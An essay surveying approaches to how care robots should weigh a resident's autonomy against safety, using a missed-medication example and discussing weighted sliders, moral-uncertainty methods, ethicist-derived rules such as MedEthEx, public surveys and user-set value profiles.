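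A resident might choose 0.5 because they want a robot that is persistent but discreet. For the first few rounds, the robot behaves that way. Then, as the reminders lose their value, reporting and logging tie at 0, and a tie-break rule in the code determines whether the care worker finds out. Moving the slider slightly down makes the robot report, and moving it slightly up makes it log. The resident could reasonably conclude that the robot can't give another reminder.

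They need a different rule. A veto on any action that scores below −0.5 on either value would leave only the reminder. A rule that picks the action with the highest worse score would also choose the reminder, since its worse score is −0.1 and the other actions' worse scores are −1.

The scores matter as much as the weight. Given the scores for reporting and logging, the robot will choose the reminder at some weight only if the reminder's two scores add up to more than zero. If the reminder scores 0.05 on each value, the robot gives another reminder only when the weight is between 0.475 and 0.525, a range that most people would move the slider past without noticing. Whoever writes the scores therefore decides how much of the slider's range, if any, leads to the compromise.

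### Weighting moral theories by credence

People may also disagree about which moral theory is right. Under one theory, residents' decisions about their own medicine might be final, while under another only the effect on health matters. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with the credences adding up to 1. Each action also has a choiceworthiness under each theory, which is how strongly the theory supports it. The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying an action's choiceworthiness under each theory by that theory's credence, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. This is the same sum as before, with credences in place of value weights.

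The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also covers the simpler proposal of following the theory with the highest credence and ignoring the rest. This needs no common scale, but it can be reckless. Someone with 51% credence in a theory that mildly favours an action would take that action even if their other 49% were in theories on which it is an atrocity. Other philosophers deny that a person's uncertainty about morality affects what they ought to do. That view doesn't help a robot builder much, because the robot has to do something and its builder doesn't know which theory is true.

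Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assume that the credences reflect the system designer's beliefs or a survey of the people with a stake in the system. These sources are very different. A survey measures how popular a theory is, which offers little reassurance to a resident who holds a minority view.

The harder problem is that the theories may not share a scale. Multiplying all of a theory's ratings by ten leaves its preferences among actions unchanged but changes the sum. If the health theory's ratings run from −10 to +10 and the other theory's still run from −1 to +1, the medication robot reports until w reaches about 0.86 and logs only above about 0.94. At 0.7 it used to log the missed dose, but now it reports it, although nobody has changed the setting. There is no obviously right scale to use. Kant's ethics classifies an action as satisfying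 or violating the moral law, and contains no figure for how many units of health a broken promise is worth.

The encyclopedia groups the responses into three kinds. One kind looks for common ground between theories. A theory that values only wellbeing and a theory that values both wellbeing and autonomy may agree on what a unit of wellbeing is worth, so that unit can be used to convert between their scales. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes a modest version that allows comparisons within classes of theories that share strong enough principles. It helps little with a theory that treats every refusal as final. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend another response, that all moral theories rate actions on a single universal scale. Critics doubt that rival theories use the same scale, or that anyone could find out whether they do.

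The remaining response rescales each theory's ratings to the same spread, usually the same variance, and then weights them by the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this "variance voting" in small simulated worlds based on the runaway trolley, against a method that gives each theory a budget of votes to allocate tactically. Under tactical voting, the theory with slightly more credence usually determined the action completely. In one case, the agent could push one man in front of the trolley, let it hit a larger group, or take a middle option and divert it towards two people. Tactical voting almost never chose the middle option, while variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close.

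But adding a bad option can change which of the other options variance voting selects. This happened in many cases when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that both theories condemned. It can also happen with the medication scores. After rescaling, a robot with w at 0.5 reminds the resident again. Suppose there were a fourth option that nobody would want, such as the robot switching itself off for a month, with 0 for autonomy and −5 for wellbeing. This would widen the spread of the wellbeing scores, so rescaling would shrink the wellbeing differences between the original three options, and the robot would log the missed dose instead. Rescaling also doesn't help the reminder that scored −0.1 on both values, because the result is still a weighted sum.

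Credences could also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict how many lives the insulin would save, so they lower the credence in utilitarianism only for the action of saving the insulin. This leads to a result that looks absurd, in which the robot rejects the action that every theory ranks highest.

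In the medication case, the combined score can favour an action that both theories rate lower. Reminding rates 2 and logging 1 under a theory of rights, and they rate 10 and 9 under a theory of benefit, so reminding is better under both. If the robot cannot predict the effects of another reminder, it might give the benefit theory a credence of 0.1 for reminding and 0.9 for logging, with the rest going to the rights theory. Reminding then scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, and logging scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. This result would be awkward to explain to a care worker, but Szabo and Modgil do not think such results are necessarily a fault. They regard them as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

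### Looking back from each outcome

Kolker and colleagues turn the verdicts of different theories into arguments instead of adding them up. They use a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection, in which the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible given what they knew at the time. Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can defend the choice because they had a good chance of something far better. Taking the apple has no such defence, so the coin toss is the better choice.

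In the 2023 program, each possible outcome supports an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of a different action attacks this argument if, under some moral theory, that outcome is better and the action leading to it also had better prospects beforehand. The program picks the action most likely to lead to an outcome whose argument is not attacked.

The test case is a thought experiment in which an automated university library must decide, the night before a test, whether to recommend a book to a student based on the fact that all the other students borrowed it. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, with a 0.05 chance that the others find out how the library used their data. The program recommends the book if only passing matters, and also if discovery is as bad as passing is good. If discovery is five times as bad, recommending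 the book has an expected utility of 0.29, against 0.30 for not recommending it, so the program does not recommend it. The program also does not recommend the book if a rule forbids misusing the data, even when passing is the only other thing that counts.

Someone has to set the utilities and the forbidden outcomes. The researchers built a web app in which a user can change both and see which arguments attack which. They admit that combining incompatible theories could produce a "worst of both worlds" choice.

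In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method from single actions to plans and let stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed. They ran it on a longer version of the case of Hal, the diabetic who could take his neighbour Carla's insulin. One theory counted only Hal's life and another only Carla's. If Hal's theory ranked first, any chance of saving him justified the risk to Carla, but if hers did, he had to wait at home. When the two ranked equally, the program chose taking the insulin because Hal was in greater danger, but it also flagged a dilemma because he might take the insulin and still die. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing did not change the choice but made it harder to defend.

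The planner discards any plan that another plan beats on every count before it compares arguments. This keeps compromises that a weighted sum would miss. Kolker and colleagues note that a common shortcut, keeping only the plans that some set of weights would select, may discard the plan that ranks best under their procedure. They expect the planner's computing time to grow exponentially, and they recommend it only for small problems.

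A procedure that keeps the compromise as an option may still not choose it. Suppose the outcomes in the medication case are certain and the two values have equal rank. Reporting then loses to both alternatives on autonomy, logging loses to both on wellbeing, and reminding loses once on each. Every action receives two attacks, so the result is a draw. The planner can break draws by choosing the plan with the lowest non-moral cost, which in a care home might well be the one that takes the least staff time. Whoever defines that cost would then determine which action the robot takes.

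### Stopping to ask

A robot can also ask a person to decide. Dignum and colleagues consider a companion robot that has to respect its user's freedom of choice while following the doctor's care plan. They want robots to be able to request human intervention and explain why they cannot decide alone. The designer then doesn't have to rank the values, but must still set how close or serious a conflict must be before the robot asks, whom it asks, how long it waits, and what it does if nobody answers.

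In the medication case, asking a care worker what to do about the missed dose also reports it, and asking the resident is in effect another reminder, so asking is not neutral. The resident can still settle the matter in advance by telling the robot whom it may consult and about what.

### Learning an order of reasons from corrections

A robot can act and let someone correct it afterwards, instead of asking at the time. Reason-based moral agents are built on this idea. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz et al., 2024) sets out the formal model, and the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) builds and tests such an agent in simulation.

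The simulated robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the robot may knock them into the water, and sometimes fall in by themselves. The robot works with rules that link a fact to a duty, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them" or "someone is on the bridge, so don't push them off". It also keeps an order of priority among the rules. At each step it does the following:

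1. It finds the rules whose facts hold at that moment.
2. If their duties conflict, it drops those that rank lower. If it has learned no order between them, it picks at random.
3. If a remaining duty is a task, such as a rescue, it carries out the task. If the remaining duties are only prohibitions, it removes the actions that would break them and gets on with its delivery.

This combines a veto with a priority order, but nobody has to write the order in advance. When the robot gets something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it should have followed and why. The robot adds that rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it acted on.

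A care robot of this kind might log a missed dose without reporting it because the resident refused the medicine. A nurse might then tell the robot that it should have reported the missed dose because the medicine was insulin. From then on, it would rank that reason above the refusal. Which missed doses it reports in future depends heavily on the reason the nurse gives. If she says only "because the resident missed a dose", the robot will report missed painkillers as well.

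Dargasz compared the reason-based robot with one that learned from numerical rewards. In one test, a person was drowning while another stood in the way on the bridge. The reason-based robot had learned to put rescue first, so it knocked the second person into the water on its way to save the first. The reward-based robot waited for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time, without knocking anyone in. Dargasz argues that it had only learned how long people take to drown in that simulation, and that this would not carry over to the real world. This is a fair point about training, but most people would still prefer a robot that waits when it knows there is time.

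Dargasz's stronger argument is that reward-based robots can have hidden thresholds. Such a robot might change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11, only because of how someone chose the rewards. The slider for w has the same defect at 0.38. A reason-based robot has no such thresholds because it does not weigh probabilities, but it therefore puts rescue first even when the rescue will probably fail. Dargasz accepts this as a limitation.

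The judge in these experiments was another piece of software with fixed rules, so the experiments do not show what happens when a resident and a daughter correct the robot in opposite directions. Dargasz envisages a person or group in the role, but not just anyone, and worries that relying on public opinion would make popularity the test of a good reason. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and starting the robot with some widely accepted reasons already in order of priority. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the design, with an AI therapy assistant as its example. It leaves the role open, so the feedback could come from the user, an overseer, an expert committee, an agreed set of norms, or some mixture of these.

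## The view that designers and ethicists should fix the balance

One view is that a robot's designers, advised by ethicists, should set the balance between autonomy and safety before delivery, and that nobody should be able to change it afterwards.

One argument for a fixed balance is that care workers can tell what it means when a robot sends no alert. If every robot in a building reports a missed dose at the same point, a night-shift worker who gets no alert knows that no resident has reached that point. If each resident has a different setting, the lack of an alert could mean different things for different residents. A fixed balance is also easier to test. Five sliders with ten positions each give 100,000 combinations, and since a tiny movement of one slider can switch the robot from logging to reporting, a maker can't test a few combinations and assume that the robot will work as intended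 in the rest.

A fixed balance also makes it clearer who is responsible for a bad outcome. If a robot does not report a missed dose and the resident ends up in hospital, a maker that fixed the balance has to defend it, whereas a maker that sold a slider can blame whoever moved it, perhaps an 85-year-old who had no idea that this would stop the calls. Fixing the balance also removes the risk that other people will set the slider badly on a resident's behalf. An anxious daughter may turn it up until the robot reports everything, a manager short of staff may turn it down, and a resident with early dementia may agree to either.

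These are good arguments for fixing a balance, but they don't settle what it should be. The most developed answer comes from the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who have worked on it since the mid-2000s.

### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, was a plain utilitarian adviser. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from −2 to +2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two and added up the results. Because killing one person to save five can produce the highest total under this method, the Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. He held that people have several duties, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, which isn't enough for a program.

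Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* how their next program, MedEthEx, learned a rule for such conflicts. When a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, the program advises the health worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each action gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each of three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough to make it, is under no outside pressure such as lack of money, and is not driven by pain or irrational fear.

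The possible harm is none, moderate or severe, the possible benefit also has three levels, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 case profiles. The program was given four of them, with the ethicists' verdicts. The scores below are for accepting the refusal. Trying again has the opposite scores for harm and benefit.

| Refusal | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
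|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | −2 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| A medicine that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | −1 | +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because the patient denies having cancer | −1 | −1 | +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0 | −2 | +1 | Try again |

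The program also used each case with the two actions swapped as an example of a wrong answer. It then searched for minimum differences in score that would include all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The rule it found is that the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or give up a large benefit. The rule also gave the right answer for the other 14 profiles. The worker accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 profiles and tries again in seven.

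A slider could not have produced this rule. Anderson and colleagues say that simple weights cannot express how the duties relate, and two of their training cases prove it. Let a, b and c be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Accepting the religious refusal is 3 points better for autonomy and 4 points worse on each of the other duties, so it requires 3c > 4(a + b). Trying again with the chemotherapy patient requires 2(a + b) > 2c, so a + b must be greater than c. Together these give 3c > 4c, which is impossible. Ethicists who hold both verdicts therefore need a rule with conditions in it, which is a point in favour of having specialists write the rule.

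The evidence that the rule is correct is weaker. The right answers came from a book by Buchanan and Brock and from the project's ethicist, whose views the paper describes as reflecting a general consensus. Success on the other 14 profiles shows that the program summarised those views neatly, but not that a resident ought to live by them.

### When the reminder robot calls someone

The Andersons then put a rule of this kind into Nao, a humanoid robot that brings people their medicine and reminds them to take it. According to Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, an overseer, typically a doctor, tells the robot when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the medicine's greatest benefit and how long that benefit would take to wear off. The robot updates the scores over time, and it reminds the patient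 or emails the overseer once the rule favours doing so.

Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, gives the thresholds from a later version. The robot notifies staff if doing so is better than silence by at least 1 point on harm or at least 3 points on benefit. If the gap in harm grows steadily to its maximum of 4 over eight hours, it reaches 1 after two hours, and the robot notifies staff. If the medicine offers a large benefit but missing it does no harm, the benefit gap takes six hours to reach 3 at the same pace. If the benefit is only moderate, the gap never exceeds 2, so the robot never notifies staff.

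That is more sensible than calling the nurse after every third refusal. But although the principle is fixed, the doctor's estimates are still adjustable. A cautious doctor who enters "severe" for a medicine that a colleague would call "moderate" gets messages about the same resident sooner.

The robot's rule also omits the adviser's condition about fully autonomous decisions. MedEthEx accepts a fully autonomous refusal whatever the harm. The robot's rule, as Scientific American gives it, assumes a competent adult and is to challenge the patient whenever failing to do so would allow harm or badly neglect their welfare. MedEthEx would accept the refusal of the man who declines antibiotics on religious grounds, while the robot would report it. This difference may be defensible, since telling a doctor is milder than pressing the patient. Still, it is a large change in how much autonomy counts,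 and a resident would have no way of noticing it.

### Which ethicists, and why only ethicists

Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* (2014) turned the method into a general tool that questions an ethicist about example cases and builds a rule from the answers. The program checks the answers for contradictions, meaning opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. Few people who set a slider by feel would pass this check. When the program finds a contradiction, the ethicist has to name a difference between the cases or use a finer scale.

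Anderson and Anderson want a consensus of ethicists to determine the principles. They expect consensus in most areas where robots will work, partly because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists really disagree, they say, machines should not make the decisions. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies the approach to both a simulated and a physical robot.

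Leaving disputed cases to people sounds prudent, but with an untaken pill even waiting or asking favours one side.

The Andersons later helped develop a role for public opinion. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy*, propose writing short scenarios in which values conflict, asking people to choose, and using machine learning to extract principles from their answers. These principles could guide both policy and machines. Experts would keep a strong role, and citizens' preferences could break ties when experts cannot agree. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* likewise presents large online studies as an additional resource for political decisions, not a replacement for expertise.

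### Would people accept one rule?

Vanderelst and Willems asked the public about a case almost identical to the medication case. They took the role of robot developers and looked for rules that nearly everyone would accept. A reader poll on the robotics site Robohub used the same character, Annie. The stated reason for the poll was that debates about robot ethics often reflect only the views of academics, engineers and lawmakers.

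In the survey, Annie does not want to take her medicine. Without it she will develop one of eight conditions, which range from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, people ticked which of 12 robot actions they considered permissible. Six concerned privacy, from doing nothing to texting people on a list that Annie cannot change. The other six concerned autonomy, from accepting her decision to holding her down and giving her the medicine by force. People also ranked each set of actions by how badly it violated Annie's privacy or autonomy.

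Of 304 people recruited online, 223 remained after checks on attention and location. They disagreed a good deal. Agreement between their rankings was 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Agreement on what was permissible exceeded 75% for about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition. The seriousness of the condition mattered less than one might expect. In the fitted model, going from the mildest condition to the most serious raised the share of people who accepted a typical autonomy-limiting action by about ten percentage points.

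Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the answers:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain anyone.
- It should always do something if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
- For the three most serious conditions, it should record the refusal and tell the doctor, a trusted person or both.
- For the less serious conditions, it should never limit the person's autonomy, for example by blocking a doorway or switching off the television.

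They regard this as a promising result for their method, but it is weak support for one fixed balance. People agreed at the extremes, and the prohibition on restraint would make a good fixed limit. They split over whether the robot may tell the doctor when the condition is less serious, which is where the choice between autonomy and safety arises every day. The Andersons' robot reports any harm, so its threshold falls where people disagree. The two sides also score the actions differently, since the Andersons always count repeating the request as a violation of Annie's autonomy, whereas most people in the survey did not think it violated her autonomy at all.

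Some of the disagreement may come from the scenario. Annie gives no reason for refusing, and under the ethicists' rule the reason can decide the case. Vanderelst and Willems suspect that people filled in missing details differently and would agree more about a real robot in a known setting. They may be right, but the people they asked were online workers in the United States with a median age of 34, and few worked in health care. Care home residents might agree with each other more, or agree on a different answer.

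### The argument borrowed from self-driving cars

A similar debate took place over self-driving cars in the 2010s. Jason Millar, who works on the ethics of engineering, imagined a car that is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compared this with end-of-life choices, where doctors need the patient's consent, and argued in 2014 that a designer who makes the choice for the passenger is paternalistic. The philosopher Patrick Lin replied the same year that adjustable ethics settings were a terrible idea. He argued that they would push responsibility onto customers without really freeing the manufacturer from it, and that harm resulting from a setting chosen in advance resembles premeditated harm.

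Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) described one possible design for such a control in *The Ethical Knob*. The passenger can turn it towards altruism (favouring people outside the car) or egoism (favouring those inside), or set it to an impartial position in between. The manufacturer's job is to carry out the passenger's choice.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) gave the best-known argument against this in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*. They see a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. The figures here are illustrative and give my yearly risk of dying, per million:

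| | Other cars impartial | Other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| My car impartial | 2 | 4 |
| My car selfish | 1 | 3 |

A selfish setting lowers a person's risk by one, whatever other people choose. So everyone chooses it and faces a risk of 3, when they could all have had 2. Even people who would like to be impartial may choose the selfish setting if they expect others to take advantage of them. A compulsory setting that minimises total harm lowers everyone's risk to 2, so it is in each person's own interest.

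This argument works for cars because one person's setting changes other people's risk. The setting on a reminder robot in the home of someone who lives alone mostly doesn't. Mr Patel's risk of harm is the same whether or not Mrs Jones next door lets her robot log her missed painkillers. There is therefore no dilemma for a compulsory setting to solve, and Lin's worry about premeditated harm to strangers mostly disappears. Millar's comparison with a competent patient's right to refuse medicine becomes stronger, because here that right applies directly.

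Some choices do put neighbours at risk, such as stopping treatment for an infectious disease or telling the robot to ignore a gas cooker left on. In a care home, cautious settings can also endanger other residents by producing too many alerts. Suppose one night worker looks after 40 residents for eight hours, and each alert takes ten minutes. One alert per resident takes 400 of the 480 minutes available. If everyone chooses a more cautious robot that sends three, the alerts need 1,200 minutes, and urgent ones wait in the queue with the rest. Each resident gains a little from a more cautious setting but makes everyone else less safe. That is a reason to cap alerts or sort them by urgency, but not to make every resident value safety and autonomy equally, let alone to stop someone from choosing fewer alerts.

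The argument for a fixed balance in care therefore has to rest mainly on protecting residents from mistakes and from pressure by other people.

### Is rule by ethicists paternalism?

Misselhorn objects that it is paternalistic for experts to decide what matters in a person's care, and what the robot owes that person, without involving them. Nobody has said how many ethicists the Andersons' method needs, or what gives an ethicist the authority to decide for others. Following John Rawls, she points out that careful, reasonable people disagree about ethics because the evidence conflicts, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgement depends on the lives they have led. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right carries special weight in care, where the decisions mostly affect the person being cared for.

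Adding public opinion does not resolve her objection, because it makes the paternalism "a matter of expert opinion plus majority view". She also thinks three duties are too few, because they combine physical health with psychological wellbeing and leave it unclear where dignity, privacy or simple enjoyment would fit. She would prefer the robot to learn each user's own ranking of values.

Defenders can partly answer this objection. Whether a rule is paternalistic depends mainly on its content, and experts can write one that defers to the resident. MedEthEx deferred to fully autonomous refusals, and Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's proposal to put autonomy first in the robot's design would go further. Residents can also read about a fixed rule before accepting the robot, whereas it is harder to consent to a robot that keeps learning. Misselhorn limits her own proposal to people without cognitive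 impairment, so someone else still has to choose for people who have it.

The reply works best for a rule that leans towards autonomy. It does little for a resident who would trade some autonomy for a robot that fusses but gets the ethicists' deferential one. Refusing the robot is a poor remedy if the alternative is moving into a care home. The change from MedEthEx to the reminder robot also suggests that a deferential rule may not stay deferential once engineers adapt it to a new task.

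### Designers already choose

Designers cannot avoid influencing the balance between values, even if they want to. Landuyt (2026), in the Delft master's thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, followed engineers at a robotics company and developed software to steer a wheeled robot, the PAL Tiago, through corridors where people walk. The engineers cared about patients, but one said he had not thought much about values while developing the technology, and the project lead admitted that checks on values came at the last moment.

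The standard navigation software, Nav2, favours efficient routes, so a team that keeps the defaults is choosing efficiency. Landuyt replaced it with a planner that signals early which side the robot will pass on. The code he inherited for this set a reward of 11 for keeping to a consistent, polite path and 2 for progress towards the goal, and nobody could change these numbers without editing the program. Landuyt reads them as valuing politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. That figure is too exact, because the ratio depends on the units in which the code measures each thing, but whoever chose the numbers had certainly made a value judgement, and no nurse would find it in the code.

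Landuyt then compared the two planners in simulation and asked 20 people, mostly care workers and other staff, about them. In ordinary corridor scenes, respondents from the hospital preferred Nav2, which kept its lane and was predictable. Those from the care home preferred the planner that gave way, and found Nav2's stopping and waiting inconsiderate. In an emergency scene, nearly everyone preferred the planner that gave way. The sample is small and provides little evidence about residents' views. The results still support the Andersons' demand for explicit rules, but they count against using a single rule for every building.

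Landuyt proposes one set of guidelines for hospitals and another for care homes. The care-home guidelines are inconsistent about something basic, how far the robot should stay from obstacles. The distance is wide in a table but narrow in the text a page later, and an engineer would build a noticeably different robot depending on which one they followed.

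## The view that the person receiving care should set the balance

Misselhorn objects to ethicists deciding for residents. She proposes that a care robot should instead be the resident's "moral avatar", an extension of that person's own moral character. If Mrs Jones cares more about being left alone than about her blood pressure, her robot should treat her accordingly, even if most ethicists would choose differently. The moral avatar is only a proposed design.

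### How a moral avatar would work

Misselhorn lets the resident's own ranking decide matters that mainly affect the resident. In an earlier version of the proposal, *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019), she argues that people reasonably disagree about values, and that they value different things at different stages of life, so someone of 40 cannot easily anticipate what will matter at 85. She deliberately leaves out the values of relatives and carers as long as the resident can still decide.

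A robot can be designed to promote one person's welfare without giving that person any say. Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, a utilitarian design from 2005, would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs and choose the action likely to do that person the most good. The user would fill in a long questionnaire about their medical history and lifestyle, but not about their values. Misselhorn objects that people also care about things other than their wellbeing, such as privacy.

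Her own design takes four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care about which values matter to them, and sort the answers using the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. This approach lists what people need in order to flourish, such as bodily health, the use of their mind and senses, and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. It holds that everyone is morally entitled to these things.
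2. Researchers write everyday scenarios in which the values conflict. How often, and how insistently, should the robot intervene if the resident isn't moving? Should it constantly record the resident's medical state and report it to a hospital?
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form that software can process.
4. During a training period, the resident chooses between options in the scenarios. From these choices the robot infers a value profile, which it then applies to new situations.

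All residents therefore have the same list of values, but each sets their own ranking. In the medication case, a resident who ranks autonomy high and doesn't worry much about health risks would get fewer reminders and fewer calls to the nurse than a resident with the opposite profile.

After the training period, the resident can still tell the robot whether its decisions were right, and the robot keeps adjusting the profile. The resident can also override a decision at any point. The robot regularly reports whether it is working properly and switches itself off if a fault makes it unsafe.

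Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who are not cognitively impaired. She has in mind someone who is physically frail, wants to stay at home and can still make fundamental decisions about their life. She does not intend the system for care homes. These limits exclude many of the people for whom companies and researchers are building care robots.

### Three objections of principle

For Kant, choosing and acting on moral principles is the highest form of autonomy, so a person who hands moral decisions to a machine seems to give up some autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when users cannot, and that working through the scenarios exercises their moral judgement. The first part of this reply fits a resident lying unconscious on the floor. It fits the medication case less well, because the resident is awake and in the room while the robot decides whether to call the nurse.

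Another objection is that a remote-controlled robot would leave every decision to the resident. Misselhorn points out that such a robot couldn't remind people of medicine they were about to forget, since they would have to remember to ask for the reminder.

Some critics think autonomy is the wrong value to build care around, because dependence and vulnerability are part of any care relationship. On this view, people who strongly value their independence have misunderstood what matters in care. Misselhorn finds this patronising, and she is surely right that a frail person's wish to run their own life deserves to be taken seriously. Her design also suits residents who agree with the critics, since they can rank company above independence.

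### The attentive framework

In *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) reach a similar position from the ethics of care. They argue that good care depends on the individual and that carers work out what it requires while caring, so designers should not settle every conflict between values in advance. Their "attentive framework" is a theoretical design for a robot they call an Attento.

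The framework divides values into two kinds. Intrinsic values are the goals of a care task, and the designer fixes them. Extrinsic values describe how the person wants the robot to behave while pursuing those goals, and the person can reorder them. When a robot bathes someone, for instance, hygiene, safety and privacy are intrinsic, while independence, social connectedness and quietness are extrinsic.

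The robot keeps a priority list of extrinsic values for each patient. In the main example, a robot coming to remind a patient to take their medicine must decide whether to enter the bedroom. It doesn't know that the patient has just got out of bed and is only partly dressed. If privacy is first on the list, the robot knocks. If independence is first, it also knocks, and it doesn't call a human carer. If social connectedness is first and privacy and dignity are near the bottom, it lets itself in.

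To keep the list accurate, the robot asks the patient or their guardians about the patient's values, takes account of what either tells it, consults other carers, and checks its own interpretation. Poulsen and Burmeister give no rule for cases where the patient and guardian disagree.

The person has less control here than under Misselhorn's proposal. In the bedroom example, wellbeing is the fixed goal and every ordering of the list serves it. The patient can choose how the robot delivers the medicine reminder, but not how much their health should count against their freedom to refuse. Poulsen and Burmeister also list freedom as an example of an intrinsic value, so when a patient refuses a pill, two fixed values conflict, and reordering the extrinsic values does not resolve the conflict. A designer also still decides which values are fixed for each task. Privacy, for example, is fixed at bath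 time but can be reordered when the robot brings medicine.

### What people thought of it

In 2017, Poulsen and Burmeister described a hypothetical Attento to four experts: a nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three thought the framework was sensitive to people's values and would deliver good, individual care. The computer scientist warned that the robot could become "insufferable" if it kept checking what the patient valued.

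The experts also disliked the robot's attempts at persuasion, such as bringing the medicine up to the patient's mouth. The computer ethicist suggested that the robot could block the patient's view of the television instead. That might be no better by the standards of the nurse, who ruled out threats and intimidation. Poulsen and Burmeister removed direct persuasion from the next phase.

That phase was an online survey that 102 people started and 50 finished. Respondents read two scenarios and imagined themselves as the older person, with a different value at the top of the list each time. The table shows how many of the 50 answered yes.

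| Top value | "The robot treated me as I want" | "I would trust its decision" |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 45 | 40 |
| Respect | 40 | 30 |
| Dignity | 20 | 35 |
| Privacy | 45 | 48 |
| Independence | 41 | 39 |
| Social connectedness | 38 | 37 |

On average, 38 of the 50 people felt properly treated, which Poulsen and Burmeister take as support for the framework. But when dignity came first, only 20 felt properly treated and 25 did not. The article describes only the other scenario in detail, for reasons of space, so readers cannot tell what the robot did wrong. Fewer people may have felt properly treated because they mean different things by dignity, in which case ranking it first gives the robot little guidance. Oddly, 35 people would have trusted the same decision, including at least 15 who had not said that the robot treated them as they wanted, so trust is a poor sign that a robot has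 understood someone's values.

Of those who finished, 82% wanted to be able to change how the robot makes decisions, and 66% said they would need to understand its decisions before trusting it. Poulsen and Burmeister want the robot to use "computational consciousness", software modelled on a theory of human consciousness, so that it can interpret a situation as a carer would, but they concede that patients probably could not examine or change how such a robot makes ethical decisions. Patients could still influence the priority list, but that would give them much less control than most respondents wanted.

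Only 12 of the 50 respondents were aged between 50 and 79. Ten of them said they were likely or very likely to use the robot. A third would trust it without understanding its decisions, compared with 13% of younger respondents. Poulsen and Burmeister find this encouraging, but worry that some older people may be so desperate for care that they would accept almost anything.

### Getting the profile right

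Both proposals assume that a robot can find out what a person values, but people do not always give the same answer twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People were almost perfectly consistent in easy cases, but in controversial ones they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In one of the two experiments, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so an "are you sure?" button would probably not help much.

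A moral avatar's scenarios are designed to be hard cases that set values against each other. Suppose a resident answers ten of them, with an independent 15% chance each time of giving an answer that isn't their usual one. The chance that all ten answers are typical is 0.85^10, or about 20%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 53%, but the resident would then have 30 questions to answer. People may well be more consistent about their own care than about which stranger should get a kidney, but these experiments didn't ask anyone about their own care.

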